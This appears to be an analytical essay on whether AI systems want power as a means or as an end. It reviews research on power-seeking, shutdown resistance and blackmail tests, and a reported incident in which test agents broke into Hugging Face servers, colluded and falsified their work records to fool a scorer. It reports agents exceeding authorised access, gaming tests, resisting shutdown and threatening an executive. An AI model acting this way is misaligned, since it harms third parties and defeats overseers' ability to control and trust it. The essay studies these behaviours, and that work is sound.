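Most of the evidence about human motives makes no difference to this dispute. The coffee robot would disable its switch regardless of whether rats enjoy winning fights or undergraduates will pay a dollar to set a stranger's earnings. No matter how many people love dominating others for its own sake, Zador and LeCun would still be right that a machine doesn't have to, and Stuart Russell would still be right that a machine could seek control without that desire.

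Evidence that people want power as a means is more relevant. Like Hobbes's moderate man, the robot seeks control only because it might otherwise lose what it wants. Lammers and colleagues' results on autonomy suggest that people sometimes want power for this kind of reason, and that the desire fades once something else meets the need. This shows that the pattern is more than a theoretical possibility, though not that machines will behave the same way.

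Nearly everyone could use more money and control, but few people rob banks or plot coups. Some hold back because they care about others, and some because others would stop them, as foragers stop bullies. A sufficiently capable machine might have nobody to stop it, so its restraint would have to come from its own values.

The evidence on whether people enjoy dominating others would matter if a machine learned its motives from people. LeCun himself thinks language models emulate the people who wrote their training text, some of whom liked giving orders.

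## Could an AI come to want power for itself?

An AI that learned its motives from people who liked giving orders might come to like giving them too. It could also come to want power if developers rewarded it for gaining resources so often that it kept gaining them even when they were no use, or if competition left more copies of the systems that keep what they gain.

In each case, the AI would still try to get power that did nothing for its other goals. "Want" here means only that a system reliably chooses something, so we can apply the removal test to a machine without deciding whether it has feelings.

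### When gaining resources keeps paying off

Turner's theorem was about power as a means. In a later post under the name TurnTrout, he argued that AI agents might also come to prefer power intrinsically. He assumes that people will set up AI systems to complete tasks autonomously and reliably, and that this will strengthen whatever behaviour gets tasks done. Many tasks involve seeking power, which for him includes things like money and computing time as well as authority. The AI will therefore seek power to complete those tasks, and training will repeatedly reward it for doing so. He also assumes that the parts of the system strengthened in this way will prioritise gaining power for the AI's own sake, not just for the user's benefit. He concludes that the AI will seek power for itself when it can.

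He has published two versions of this argument. In one, the AI "likely" seeks power for itself. In the other, on the AI safety research website Alignment Forum, there is only "a decent chance" that it does, and the last premise is also weaker. Someone who puts the chance at 20% could accept the second version but not the first.

Most of the premises are easy to accept, but the last one needs more support. Suppose training consists of 1,000 tasks, 900 of which require an extra hour of computing time. One agent reserves the extra hour only when it needs it, another always reserves it, and both complete every task. If training doesn't penalise wasted hours, both agents earn the same reward, and training could produce either. If training does penalise them, the second agent does worse on 100 tasks, and training favours the first. Turner acknowledges that wanting power for itself and wanting it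 temporarily for a task can lead to the same actions, so rewarding those actions might strengthen either motive. His conclusion therefore depends on how often training penalises an AI for taking more than it needs, and he doesn't estimate that.

Simple agents do sometimes make this kind of mistake. One that had learned to open chests with keys went on to collect keys while ignoring the chests. Mill thought people make it with money, but they start by wanting what money buys and come to associate money with it. Turner's AI doesn't need to enjoy anything or associate power with anything, because training directly strengthens whatever produced the successful action.

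The human evidence gives Turner's argument only modest support. The example of misers suggests that a means can become an end, but the evidence that holding power makes people love it is largely anecdotal, such as Russell's story about ladies and their servants. An agent that reserves computers it doesn't need may also have acquired a habit rather than a desire, a problem Allport faced with his rats. If so, it would stop as soon as the habit put it at a disadvantage.

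Turner's examples are mostly undramatic. An AI reserves extra computing time for experiments "just in case", or skims a little of the money it makes for its user into its own Bitcoin wallet. In a more dangerous case, it copies itself to other computers and explains that this will help it serve the user better. It might believe the explanation, and it might care about people. None of these actions requires a long-term plot. They also fall far short of dominance, since hoarding computing time gives an AI no power over anyone until somebody else needs the computers.

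### Prudence or appetite?

Turner made two predictions about AI systems built within three years of his writing. One is that it will be easier to steer agents towards seeking power than towards other goals. The other is that agents will seek power in situations unlike those they were trained in, but in ways that don't seem part of a larger plan to gain power. He calls the predictions imprecise and says that their failure would be some evidence that he was wrong.

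The commenter gwern replied that both predictions already seemed true, and that ordinary instrumental reasoning would explain them. An agent that has to handle many kinds of tasks for many kinds of people does well to keep some savings and a little spare computing time, even if it can't say what they are for, just as people buy insurance. He also questioned whether the distinction makes sense inside a machine, since at some level any agent stops deliberating and acts. A muscle contracts automatically when a nerve signals it, and the movement is still a means to something else.

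Another commenter put this last point to Turner and paraphrased his answer. Turner said that the desire belongs to the agent as a whole, and that the parts he had written about just seek power, without having desires of their own or carrying out a larger plan that calls for it. Gwern replied that he didn't understand this answer. It also gives us no way to tell such an agent from a prudent one.

But we can tell them apart with the removal test. A careful homeowner stops insuring her house after she sells it. Suppose an agent has been saving computing time, then learns that it has finished its last task and that nobody will give it another. Prudence no longer gives it a reason to save, so if it keeps saving, gwern's explanation fails.

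In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) ran a test close to this one on ten language models. They gave each model seven computer tasks of the sort a remote office worker might do. Each task had an official procedure and a shortcut, such as moving credits out of another team's budget or disabling a control that was about to shut something down. In two versions of the tasks, the rules allowed the shortcut, but it helped with the task in only one of them. The differences they report imply that the models took the shortcut in 17 of 210 runs when it was useful and in 1 of 210 when it was useless.

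Other results suggest that the models took the shortcut to complete the task. When the rules forbade it but the official procedure worked, they took it in 4 of 210 runs, and when the official procedure was blocked, they took it in 37 of 210. A later review confirmed that in 83 of the 86 cases across the whole experiment, the model took the shortcut to complete the task, and in 74 of these it had tried the official procedure first. An AI that liked a large budget for its own sake would have had no reason to wait until the official procedure failed.

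However, the scoring recorded whether a model took the shortcut, not whether it used the official route to ask for slightly more than it needed. Turner's prediction is largely about such small excesses. The tasks were also short, and a desire for power might appear only when an agent has time to accumulate something.

Azarm, Wei and Nambiar (2026), in *SysAdmin*, tested more directly whether models go beyond what a task requires. They had seven models complete a total of 2,800 tasks as system administrators on a Linux computer, and used another model to flag any excess. It flagged 51 tasks, and human reviewers agreed that 40 of them, or 1.4% of all tasks, involved power-seeking. Corrected rates for the seven models ranged from zero to 5.6%. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest rate, and often started on later tasks before anyone had assigned them. Azarm and colleagues think it did this partly out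 of confusion.

The true rate of small excesses could be higher. The researchers had told the judge not to count unneeded use of administrator privileges where this was standard practice, but an administrator who takes privileges she doesn't need because everyone does is quite close to what Turner had in mind. They also checked only a sample of the tasks the judge had passed as harmless. Models sought power more often in longer tasks, at a rate of 8.7% in tasks of 16 to 20 steps and 1.0% in tasks of five or fewer. A model may take more steps because it is struggling, and a struggling model has more reason to seek power as a means, so the higher rate doesn't show that models wanted power for its own sake.

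### Does more training make it worse?

If rewarding a model for completing tasks strengthens a tendency to seek power, the tendency should grow as training goes on. Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, tested this on OLMo-3-7B-Think, whose developers released versions from many points in its training. The last stage of training rewarded the model for solving problems whose answers a computer can check, in areas such as mathematics and programming. The researchers gave each version they tested the same 76 scenarios, on subjects such as avoiding shutdown, copying itself and hiding its actions, and another model judged whether the answers showed signs of seeking power or deceiving people.

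Before this stage, 38% of the answers did, up from 25% at an earlier point. The share rose to 46% early in the stage and then fell to 12% by the end. In a larger model from the same family, the share also fell, from 36% at the earlier point to 22% at the end of training. The early peak is uncertain because a second judge agreed with the first on only 55% of the answers there, little better than a coin toss. The judges agreed on 88% of the final answers, so the eventual fall is more reliable.

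This counts against the idea that any training by reward makes a model seek power. But Turner assumes that many of the rewarded tasks involve seeking power, and a model can solve an equation without acquiring a budget or outmanoeuvring anyone. A fairer test would train one model on tasks like running a business, where gaining resources usually helps, and another on similar tasks where gaining more than necessary loses points. If the first model went on to take resources it had no use for and the second didn't, Turner would have good evidence for his last premise.

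### How easily can people steer a model towards power?

Turner's prediction that models would be easier to steer toward power than toward other goals is harder to assess. When Azarm and colleagues told Gemini 2.5 Pro to acquire extra privileges and carry on despite signals to stop, the judge found power-seeking in all 40 runs. So people can easily get at least one model to seek power by asking, but they can get models to do many other things the same way, and this result doesn't show that power is easier.

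Researchers can also steer a model by changing its internal activity. They have it answer questions in two opposite ways, record the difference in its internal activity, and later add that difference to push its answers in one direction. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) instructs the model to answer as someone "who actively seeks to maximize their power and influence", and then as someone who values humility and shared control. The method captures the difference between playing an ambitious person and playing a modest one, and a model, like an actor, could play either without being ambitious or modest itself.

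It also doesn't separate wanting power as a means from wanting it as an end. The ambitious character in the instructions believes power is necessary to achieve meaningful objectives, so he wants it at least partly as a means. Similarly, the scoring guide in *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) gives high marks to any answer that shows a willingness to gain authority, even for altruistic reasons, so a nurse who wanted to run her ward only to improve the night handover would score well.

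### Copying people, and copying stories about machines

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, thinks that arguments like Turner's rest on too many hidden assumptions to show that AI will inevitably seek power. He wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) that people who don't build AI systems underestimate how often such neat arguments turn out to be wrong. He thinks models have a wide range of humanlike motivations, or "personas", rather than one goal that they pursue single-mindedly. In his view, they inherit these personas from the human writing they first learn from, and later training mostly selects among them.

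But he thinks one of the personas could be power-hungry. An AI might get such a personality from fiction, and he compares it to people who enjoy the idea of being "evil masterminds" more than whatever the masterminds are trying to achieve. That would be an intrinsic desire for power, and perhaps a dominance motive too. He also worries that science fiction about AI rebelling against humanity could shape how a model expects itself to behave.

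Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested whether writing about AI has this sort of effect. They trained four versions of a small language model from scratch, varying only the training text about AI. They then told each version that it was an AI assistant and gave it scenarios with two possible actions, one of them misaligned, meaning contrary to what its developers would want. In one scenario, the assistant is designing its successor and can secretly make it loyal to the assistant's own values. The table shows how often each version chose the misaligned action. The documents the researchers added to the training data described AI systems in scenarios like those in the first column, but they wrote none for the scenarios in the second.

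| What the model read | Scenarios like those in the added documents | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Web text plus documents about misbehaving AI | 51% | 40% |
| Web text plus documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

What a model reads about AI clearly affects its choices. But the documents about misbehaving AI raised the rate by only six percentage points and had no effect on the other scenarios. The model may just have learned what the AI did in those stories. Documents about well-behaved AI had a far larger effect that carried over to new scenarios, even though they made up only about 1% of what the model read.

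The researchers then trained the models further to make them helpful assistants. The version trained on examples of good behavior still chose the misaligned action less often than the version trained on ordinary text (9% against 34%, when the researchers also instructed the models to be helpful, honest and harmless). The version trained on extra stories about misbehaving AI also behaved better than the ordinary version after this further training. So developers may be able to counteract such stories with fairly little effort, at least in a small model.

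The scenarios covered deception, flattery and other faults as well as power-seeking, so the results aren't specific to power. Tice and colleagues also designed the misaligned actions to be useful for many different goals, so a model that chose to avoid shutdown might have been portraying an AI that wanted to survive for the sake of another goal.

Tice and colleagues changed what models read about machines, but models also read a great deal about people, so the evidence on human motives matters too. On average, people deny that they enjoy coercing others, but about a quarter of the players in the Power Game would pay just to decide a stranger's earnings. A model that copied a randomly chosen person would be unlikely to want others to fear it, though it might well enjoy making decisions for them.

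However, people write disproportionately about those who want power. Historians have written far more about Stalin than about junior clerks who were content with their jobs, and novelists need villains. But most of these writers disapprove of tyrants, and a model can learn that disapproval too.

A single model can also play many characters, so its average behavior, like that of people, could hide the cases that matter most. Suppose a model behaves well on average, but one conversation in 100,000 brings out a character who enjoys controlling people. If the model has ten million conversations a day, that character would appear about 100 times a day.

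Given the human evidence, the most plausible way for an AI to acquire a desire for power is by imitating people. Some people do seem to have this desire, and models learn from people. A model can lack the brain mechanisms that make winning rewarding for a rat and still behave like someone who has them. It is uncertain whether the model would keep behaving that way when doing so put it at a disadvantage, or would stop playing the part.

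### What models say they want

Early attempts to measure language models' motives relied on asking them. *Utility Engineering* (2025) estimated how much each model valued various outcomes and compared this with how much power each outcome involved. The models moderately favoured outcomes that gave power without coercion. Larger models strongly disfavoured outcomes that gave power through physical force, though some capable ones still favoured them. People are similarly more willing to say that they want to lead than that they want to coerce. But developers train models to object to violence, so we would expect them to do so when asked.

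Researchers have also given models the kind of picture-story test that McClelland used on managers. *AI Through the Human Lens* (2025) points out that many of the pictures are unpublished, so a model is less likely to repeat a memorised answer. But a model, like a novelist, can write a convincing story about a tyrant without wanting power. Even in people, power scores from these stories have almost no correlation with scores from questionnaires.

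A model's answers would still be useful if they predicted what it did. *Mind the Value-Action Gap* (2025) compared what six models said they valued with the actions they chose, and found large gaps. In one example, about health in Nigeria, a model said it disagreed with the value of social power, then chose an action that expressed it. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026), which used nearly 5,000 scenarios, found that letting models reason first doesn't close the gap, since a model can arrive at an admirable principle and then write something that ignores it.

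Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether models would work harder for outcomes that matched their stated preferences. Seven models first chose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving the lives of people from different countries, and each model's choices were highly consistent. Zhou and Ackerman then gave the models writing tasks, including essays and grant proposals, and told them that if their work was judged the best, a sponsor would bring about a particular outcome, which the model had ranked either high or low. Other models compared a piece written for a high-ranked outcome with one written for a low-ranked outcome, without being told which was which.

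The judges preferred the work done for the favoured outcome 51.2% of the time, about what we would expect from chance. The models could do better work, because when the researchers urged them to make a strong effort, the judges preferred the result 76.8% of the time. So a model can rank outcomes clearly and consistently without working harder for those at the top.

None of the outcomes gave the model any power, so the experiment doesn't rule out that an offer of power would motivate it. But the experiment is a good reason not to infer a drive for power from answers like those in *Utility Engineering*. For the same reason, a model's answers can't reassure us that it has no interest in power.

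A better method is to have models choose between tasks and then do the ones they choose. *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) did this with 20 models. The models tended to avoid tedious work and questions whose honest answers would be unwelcome, even if helpful. They preferred tasks that called for the kind of thing they write when free to write anything, and they preferred technical jobs to selling property. The main findings do not include a preference for power.

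Avoiding unwelcome answers fits Turner's theory fairly well. He had suggested that flattery develops in a similar way, with people rewarding a model for answers they like until pleasing them becomes a priority in itself. If training can make a model value approval for its own sake, perhaps it can do the same with power. But the same behaviour could come from imitation, since people avoid awkward conversations too.

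Researchers could adapt Wang and colleagues' method to test for a desire for power. For example, a model could choose between two equally long tasks. In one, it would decide how to divide a sum of money between two strangers, and in the other it would write up a decision that someone else had already made. Researchers could rule out concern for the strangers as the motive by using pairs of divisions that the model had shown it liked equally, as Gomez-Martinez and Herz did with people. If the model still reliably chose to decide, and accepted some tedious work to do so, we would have the same kind of evidence that we have for people.

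### Competition among AI systems

Zador and LeCun argued that AI has no drive to dominate because it did not go through natural selection. The AI researcher Dan Hendrycks argued in 2023 that something like natural selection could still shape AI. *Utility Engineering* summarises the worry that such pressures could lead AI systems to spread systems similar to themselves.

No one has to intend this kind of selection. Suppose two versions of an AI agent start out equally common, and one tends to hold on to money and computing time. If this helps it run 10% more copies of itself each month, while the other version's numbers stay the same, it will be almost ten times as common as the other after two years. Companies might speed this up without meaning to, because a company whose agents win more business can afford to run more of them.

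Developers also select for obedience, because companies want systems that follow instructions and customers won't keep an assistant that spends their money on itself. If developers found and withdrew 15% of the grasping copies each month, that would outweigh the 10% growth, and the version would gradually disappear. If they found only 5%, it would continue to spread. They would also be more likely to miss the copies that were good at hiding their behavior, so a partly successful search could leave them with systems that are both grasping and secretive. Amodei agrees that companies want obedient systems, but describes training as "more an art than a science".

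Even if selection favoured systems that gain and keep resources, those systems wouldn't have to want power for its own sake. A system that kept resources because they were useful would spread just as fast as one that liked having them. Either motive could also have evolved in our ancestors. Evolution seems to have made winning a fight rewarding in itself for some rodents, but this took a great many generations. It appears to have produced a strong desire for power in a few people and a weak one in most.

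The human evidence therefore supports selection least as a source of an intrinsic desire for power in today's AI systems. Developers build and test each new model deliberately, which is more like breeding dogs than leaving wolves in a forest, and breeders can produce docile animals from ancestors that were not docile. This argument depends on people continuing to do the selecting. Amodei thinks AI systems may be only a year or two from building their successors on their own, and a developer who leaves that work to them also leaves them much of the selection.

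## What were AI systems after when they exceeded their authority?

In tests on ordinary office work, AI models rarely took more access than they needed. But in July 2026, about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They gained administrator control of some of its computers, which nobody had authorised them to use. If they wanted that control for its own sake, the break-in would be the best evidence so far of an AI with an intrinsic desire for power.

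Two accounts of the incident, both published in August, suggest that the agents were mostly trying to pass a test. One is a technical report by OpenAI. The other is by three outside researchers: Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

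### An impossible task

The test was ExploitGym, a set of 898 computer security tasks. In each one, an agent has to break into a program through one particular flaw and bring back a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40% of the programs can't be broken into this way, because the flaw doesn't lead to the flag. They hadn't intended this. OpenAI found 198 tasks (22%) that no model had ever solved.

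OpenAI set tens of thousands of agents to work on these tasks, some of them for days. It meant to keep them apart, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and did not intend to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model, with some of its safeguards turned off.

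Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task without breaking into the program. But they believed that a scorer would read the record of their work and fail any agent that hadn't used the specified flaw. Much of what they did next, including most of the attack on Hugging Face, was an attempt to fool that scorer. OpenAI had not set up any such check, so an agent could have passed just by handing in the flag.

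### The answers or the marking scheme

Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mainly wanted to understand how the scorer worked. The agents hoped Hugging Face held records of other ExploitGym runs that would show this. The researchers had an AI model label the reasons 100 agents gave in the busiest hour for joining the attack, and an agent could have several reasons.

| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
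|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to break into | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The scorer was the main reason for about 60 of these agents, and solutions or records for about 30.

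OpenAI instead describes the agents as trying to cheat by finding solutions online, and Fortune (2026) reported much the same in July. Wijk and colleagues' account seems more likely, since many agents were already confident that their task had no solution. But the difference hardly matters for the question of power, because whether the agents were looking for the answers or for how they would be graded, they were after a good score.

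The agents' interest in infrastructure and login details is harder to explain this way. Wijk and colleagues found that agents often had no clear idea how attacking Hugging Face would help, and just hoped to find something interesting to share. The agent that first ran its own commands on Hugging Face's servers wrote that it had a large budget and could "help broader ecosystem". These agents resemble the AI in Turner's argument, which takes extra resources just in case. But an agent with an impossible task and days to work on it also has good reason to search widely.

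None of the reasons in the table is a wish to control Hugging Face or its employees. Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's report, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and was mapping out what it could do, according to Fortune.

### The agents that gave orders

Some agents did have power over others. One organised much of the effort to fool the scorer. While it was active, it sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the message board, and the agents that accepted them often passed part of the work on to others. If any agent enjoyed being in charge, it could well have been this one.

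However, the newcomer got much of its information from the agent that had started the message board. That agent handed over its research because the newcomer had the same task and far more budget left. Someone who loved command would be unlikely to hand over their work to whoever had the most budget. The newcomer also used most of its assignments to make the agents' cheating look legitimate. So it probably wanted the other agents' obedience for the sake of the task.

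The agents didn't seem to want others to fear them either. Some pressed others to take risks, but in the messages that Wijk and colleagues quote, they appealed to promises and the good of the group. Agents also accepted limits on what they could do. One asked the group whether it could email the owner of a private dataset. Another objected that this would be social engineering (manipulating people to gain access), and the first agent dropped the idea.

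### How far to trust the stated reasons

Most of this evidence comes from the agents' chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and analysed about 1,300 records of agents' work, including their chains of thought. They estimate that these records covered slightly more than 90% of the agents' activity on the message board from 7 to 13 July. They could not question the research model itself.

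In their chains of thought, the agents wrote openly about how to cheat and how to falsify the record of their actions, and acknowledged that Hugging Face was off limits. They seemed to assume that the scorer would not read these thoughts. OpenAI also tries not to train models on their chains of thought, so the research model had less reason to learn to make them look innocent. Since the agents were so open about deceiving the scorer, they probably weren't hiding a desire for power for its own sake.

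But a frank agent can still leave out some causes of its behaviour. If training had given it a habit of probing every system it met, it might probe one without writing down a reason. People have the same problem, and McClelland thought they often don't know what they find rewarding.

A more serious problem is that Wijk and colleagues had far too much material to read themselves, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, it failed to make clear that an agent had acted maliciously and deceptively. They also didn't have time to check the labels in the table carefully, so this bias might have made the agents' motives look more innocent than they were.

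The agents' actions are therefore better evidence of what they wanted than the labels are. They built some tools to report how the scorer ran and others to falsify the record they expected it to read. These projects make sense if the agents wanted to pass the test, but would be a strange use of time if they wanted control of Hugging Face for its own sake.

The investigation also left out some of the most relevant events. By 19 July, agents had taken control of parts of OpenAI's own infrastructure. OpenAI attributes this to the same attempts to solve the tests, but Wijk and colleagues did not examine it because OpenAI had limited the investigation to events up to 13 July. They also did not examine whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. OpenAI could remove confidential information from their report, but they write that it removed nothing important to their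 conclusions, except where they note otherwise.

### When control stopped helping

Parts of the incident come close to testing whether the agents would still seek control when it didn't help with their task, though nobody planned such a removal test.

Models had failed to solve only 22% of the tasks, but these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. So agents mostly broke the rules when they couldn't succeed by following them, as the models in Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues' experiment did. If they had enjoyed breaking into systems, they would have had no reason to hold back on easy tasks. But agents finish easy tasks sooner, which leaves them less time to find the message board. OpenAI found that agents with more time to reason were more likely to take part, so time may explain some of the difference.

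The agent that organised so many others hoped that Hugging Face's systems might be connected to the programs in its own test, which would let it swap in easier ones. The agents it sent to look found no connection, and it then seemed to lose interest in the attack. We would expect this if it wanted access only as a means, but it stopped running soon afterwards, so it may just have run out of budget.

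Other agents kept going when they had nothing left to gain. Many had already seen the flag for their task and believed that the scorer would fail them whatever they did next. Some volunteered for experiments that could crash their own runs but might help the other agents. One agent that still had a very large budget hesitated, then wrote, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." Others set up programs that would send back information about the scorer after the agents themselves had submitted their work and stopped running.

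So a wish to pass its own test doesn't explain everything an agent did. But these agents were giving up their chance to keep running, which would be odd if they wanted to survive or stay in control. They seem to have wanted to help the group, or to do what it asked. We can't tell how strongly they wanted this, because they often gave up little. An agent that thinks it has already failed doesn't lose much by crashing.

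OpenAI trained the research model to work with other agents because this helps with tasks. OpenAI thinks the model then began to collaborate where OpenAI had given it no means to do so. Allport's idea of functional autonomy fits this quite well, since the agents kept cooperating when cooperation no longer served its original purpose. If training can produce this kind of cooperation, it might also lead models to keep gaining access when access no longer serves its original purpose.

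### What training had rewarded

OpenAI found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for gaining access they weren't supposed to have. In one case, an agent had to publish a post that showed a particular time, but the website didn't let it set one. The agent took full control of the machine, changed the time and received a reward. During one of the training runs behind the research model, agents probed systems outside their task more and more often.

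This kind of training is much closer to what Turner's argument assumes than training on mathematics problems. But it doesn't confirm his conclusion, because taking control of the machine was how the agent completed its task. We would also need to know what the model does when it could take control of a machine but doing so wouldn't help with its task.

OpenAI also reports that models' tendency to break into infrastructure during ExploitGym can fall more than a hundredfold when the models run with the instructions and software from its commercial products. Those instructions encourage models to stay within bounds. A strong desire for control would probably be harder to suppress. But the experiments were preliminary, OpenAI has an interest in reassuring its customers, and the hundredfold fall may be the best result. Good behavior under instructions also doesn't rule out a desire for power,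 since a person who loves power may behave well when her employer reminds her of the rules.

### Models that resisted shutdown

An AI that wanted to keep control might also try to stop people from turning it off. In 2025, the research group Palisade reported that some models sabotaged a shutdown command to finish a set of mathematics problems. OpenAI's o3 did this often. Some people took this as a sign of a survival instinct.

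Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* tested that explanation in a similar experiment with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model had to request problems one at a time and submit all its answers at the end. When it asked for the third problem, it received a message that its next request would shut the machine down. If it allowed the shutdown, it could not submit its answers.

The researchers ran each version of the experiment 1,000 times:

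| Version of the experiment | Complied at once |
|---|---|
| No advance warning of a shutdown | 7% |
| Advance warning, with an instruction to allow the shutdown | 84% |
| Instruction that allowing the shutdown came before everything else | 100% |
| The same instruction, and a warning that a newer model would replace it | 100% |
| Original instructions, but the shutdown came after it submitted its answers | 100% |

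The researchers counted the model as complying only in the 7% of runs where it immediately requested the next problem. Anything else counted as a failure to comply, even if the model only tried to save its work first, so it didn't necessarily sabotage the shutdown in all of the other 93%.

The last version is close to a removal test. Once the model had submitted its answers, staying on couldn't help it with the task, and it allowed the shutdown every time. It also allowed the shutdown before finishing the task if the instructions made clear that the shutdown mattered more. Google DeepMind therefore concluded that ambiguous instructions explained the resistance better than a survival drive did. Two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, also didn't try to avoid shutdown when they were given the clearer instructions or had already finished the task.

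When a model never resists in 1,000 runs, the true rate of resistance in that situation is very likely below 0.3%. But the researchers tested the threat of replacement only with the clearest instructions. If the model had a mild preference for survival, too weak to make it disobey a clear order, this version would not have revealed it. A more sensitive test would add the threat to the version in which the model complied 84% of the time. A drop to, say, 60% would show that the threat mattered. Google DeepMind acknowledges that a mild preference for survival remains possible.

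The results also depend a good deal on wording. Palisade's own clearer instructions did not completely eliminate resistance, and Google DeepMind found them less effective than the ones it had written. The model may also not have believed the threat. In the version with an advance warning, it wondered whether the shutdown message was part of the real puzzle in 89% of the cases where it failed to comply. If it thought it was solving a puzzle, its behavior is little evidence of what it would do if someone were really about to replace it.

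A commenter on Google DeepMind's post made a different objection, that ambiguous instructions and instrumental convergence aren't competing explanations. A model that resists shutdown to finish its mathematics problems is doing what Stuart Russell's coffee robot does. Clear instructions stop it only because it currently prioritizes following instructions over finishing the problems. This seems right. The experiments are evidence against a desire to survive for its own sake, but they support the claim that an AI can resist shutdown as a means to an ordinary goal.

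In the Hugging Face incident, clear instructions did not stop the agents. ExploitGym's instructions were to use only the specified flaw, and many agents wrote that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task. One explained why it carried on anyway: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." So clear instructions that worked for models in 2025 may not work for later models with more persistence and more time.

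### Blackmail

Anthropic tested whether models would harm the organisations they worked for to achieve their goals or avoid replacement. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) reprints part of Anthropic's account. In one scenario, Anthropic's model Claude tried to stop an executive from taking an imminent action by threatening to tell his wife and superiors about his affair. Models from every major developer that Anthropic tested were at least somewhat willing to do harmful things when they had enough autonomy and something blocked their goals. At the time, Anthropic knew of no case of this in real use.

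Claude's threat is closer to dominance than anything the agents did to Hugging Face, because the executive would have given in out of fear. But his obedience was useful to Claude, so the threat is no more evidence of a dominance motive than an armed robber's threat is. A model with that motive would also threaten an executive whose plans didn't affect it.

### An experiment like the economists' games

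Researchers could adapt the economists' games for agents like these, but the agent would need to give up something it tries not to waste. Computing budget is a good candidate, since agents in the Hugging Face incident hesitated to waste theirs.

Suppose an agent is in the middle of a difficult task and has 100 units of budget left, each of which improves its chance of success. Two other agents are working on unrelated tasks and need computing time. The first agent can spend some of its budget to choose between two ways of dividing that time, or spend nothing and let another agent choose. It values the two divisions equally, neither helps with its own task, and the other agents can't do anything for it in return.

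If the agent only wants to finish its task or help the others, it should keep all 100 units. If it reliably gives up eight units, it apparently wants to be the one who decides. The researchers should also offer it a similar choice about unused storage space. If it gives up just as many units for that, it may like making choices rather than having power over others.

The experiment would have to look like ordinary work so that the agent wouldn't treat it as a puzzle. Researchers would also have to check that the agent really tries to save its budget, because models don't always act on the preferences they state.

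Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues ran a similar test, of whether models took shortcuts that were no use to them, but didn't measure what a model would give up for control. Google DeepMind's experiment was about staying switched on, not about power over anyone. Outside researchers also can't run the new experiment on the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI has deactivated and encrypted it. They would have to use other models trained to be as persistent.

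## What would each kind of motive lead an AI to do?

Knowing which motive an AI has would be useful, because some ways of controlling an AI that wants power as a means to another goal may fail on one that wants power for its own sake. The two could behave identically for months and differ only when their circumstances changed.

### One job, two motives

Suppose a bicycle maker has an AI agent buy the parts for this year's 20,000 bicycles as cheaply as it can. A finance manager must approve any order above £5,000. Approval takes three days, and prices sometimes rise in the meantime, so the agent asks for authority to approve large orders itself. Later it asks to decide which suppliers the company pays first, because suppliers who fear late payment offer better discounts.

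An instrumental agent would make these requests because it wants cheap parts, and a power-loving agent because it wants to decide what happens to the manager and the suppliers. Either agent would save the company money, and nobody could tell from the requests which one the company had.

In December the last parts arrive. The instrumental agent no longer needs its authority and lets the company take it back. The power-loving agent still wants the authority and might propose an unnecessary review of suppliers to keep it.

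Suppose a wholesaler had offered in June to sell the agent all the remaining parts for 10% less than the lowest price elsewhere, provided the wholesaler chose the suppliers. The instrumental agent would accept, even though it would lose nearly all its power over the suppliers. The power-loving agent might refuse, and the largest discount it refused would show how much it valued control.

To the instrumental agent, the finance manager is only a source of delay, so it would have no reason to go around her if she started approving orders within a minute. The power-loving agent would still want to make her decisions for her. If it also had a dominance motive, it would want her to give way to it, and might hold up her requests just to make her do so, like Russell's official who enjoys refusing building permits. The instrumental agent could still do harm, because it would frighten suppliers whenever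 that made parts cheaper.

The company can deter both agents, but it needs a different penalty for each. Suppose going around the manager saves £20,000, but half the time the company catches the agent and adds £50,000 to the agent's recorded costs. The expected penalty of £25,000 is more than the saving, so the instrumental agent stops. The power-loving agent doesn't care about recorded costs unless they affect how much it gets to decide. To deter it, the company would have to threaten to take away authority the agent already has.

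| | Wants power as a means | Wants power for itself |
|---|---|---|
| The task is finished | Gives up control | Tries to keep control |
| A cheaper route appears | Takes it | Gives up control only for a high enough price |
| Nobody is in its way | Leaves people alone | Still wants to decide for them |
| It faces a penalty | Stops if the penalty costs its task more than control adds | Stops if it stands to lose more power than it gains |

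Threatening to shut an agent down could backfire with either motive. As with the coffee robot's off switch, an agent gains more by seizing control when a shutdown is more likely. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) treats seizing control as carrying a one-time penalty.

A clever power-loving agent might also hand back its authority in December so that the company will trust it with more in January. An agent can also start with one motive and end up with something like the other, as the agent that collected keys and ignored the chests seems to have done. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, describe a similar agent that kept collecting shields in a place with no monsters.

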